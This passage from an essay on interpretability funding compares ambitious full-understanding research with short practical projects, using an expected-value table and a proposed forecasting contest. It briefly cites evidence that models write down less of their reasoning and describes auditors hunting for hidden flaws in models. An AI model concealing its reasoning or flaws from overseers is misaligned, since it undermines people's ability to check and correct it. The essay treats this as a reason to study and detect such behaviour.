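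| Chance each year that the deadline arrives | Expected value of the ambitious project | Expected value of seven short ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| 5% | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The two plans are about equal at 10% a year, so two funders who agree about the science can disagree about what to do if one expects the deadline sooner. The example is unfavorable to the ambitious project because it assumes that the project produces nothing useful until the end, whereas Amodei thinks that every advance helps a little.

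AI could also speed up the research. Cammarata wants AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on neurons. If they made all the work three and a half times faster, the seven years would shrink to two and the break-even point would rise from about 10% a year to about 32%. But the same agents would probably also speed up the rest of AI research, which could bring the deadline closer.

Switching between the two kinds of work is probably easy at first. Scientists' work usually suffers when they move to a distant subject, but someone who trains sparse autoencoders can quickly switch to training probes, and Nanda and his colleagues expect most of a researcher's skills to carry over. Switching back may be harder after a few years of short projects, because the people who knew the old methods may have left and the tools may not fit new models. A laboratory that isn't sure could pay a few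 people to continue the older work.

Where a new researcher can contribute most also depends on what others are working on. Nanda and his colleagues were judging the field as it stood in December 2025 when they wrote that the next researcher should move towards practical work. A year later, Anthropic had moved the same way. Extra people usually add less to an approach that already has many, so this shift weakens the case for adding another researcher to practical work and strengthens the case for adding one to the more ambitious goal of full understanding. How much stronger that case is depends on how many people at Goodfire, in universities and elsewhere still pursue that goal.

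### What someone would have to believe

A funder can continue the ambitious work without thinking it will probably succeed. In the example, a 20% chance was enough. But she has to think that models divide into parts people can understand, and that enough time is left, either because the deadline is far off or because AI will make the work much faster. She should also believe that too few others are doing it. If she accepts Cammarata's argument, she would keep the aim but change the method.

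Someone who favours redirecting the work could be quite pessimistic about full understanding. They mainly need to believe that looking inside a model reveals things that its words and actions don't. The Sonnet 4.5 case and Lindsey's evidence that models are writing down less of their reasoning both support this. It would also help to believe that researchers can find proxy tasks that are hard to pass without making real progress.

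The case for stopping rests mainly on the belief that simpler methods work just as well and will continue to. The shutdown example fits this view, as do the linear probes if we count them as a simple method rather than as interpretability. DeepMind's team says it doesn't care what people call its work, but the label matters to a funder deciding what to cut. A funder could also stop because her money makes no difference. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for practical work on their models, and Amodei expects to make money from it. A charity might therefore leave the practical work to them, even if it thinks that work is more useful, and either support the ambitious work or leave the field.

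These beliefs are easier to test if people write them down first. For instance, a funder could ask Goodfire and its critics for the probability that, by the end of 2027, auditors who study individual neurons will find more hidden flaws in a model than auditors who use only probes and what the model says. If Potts and Hilton said 10% and Cammarata said 70%, one such contest would multiply the odds in favor of Cammarata's view over theirs by seven if the auditors who study neurons won, and divide them by three if they lost.
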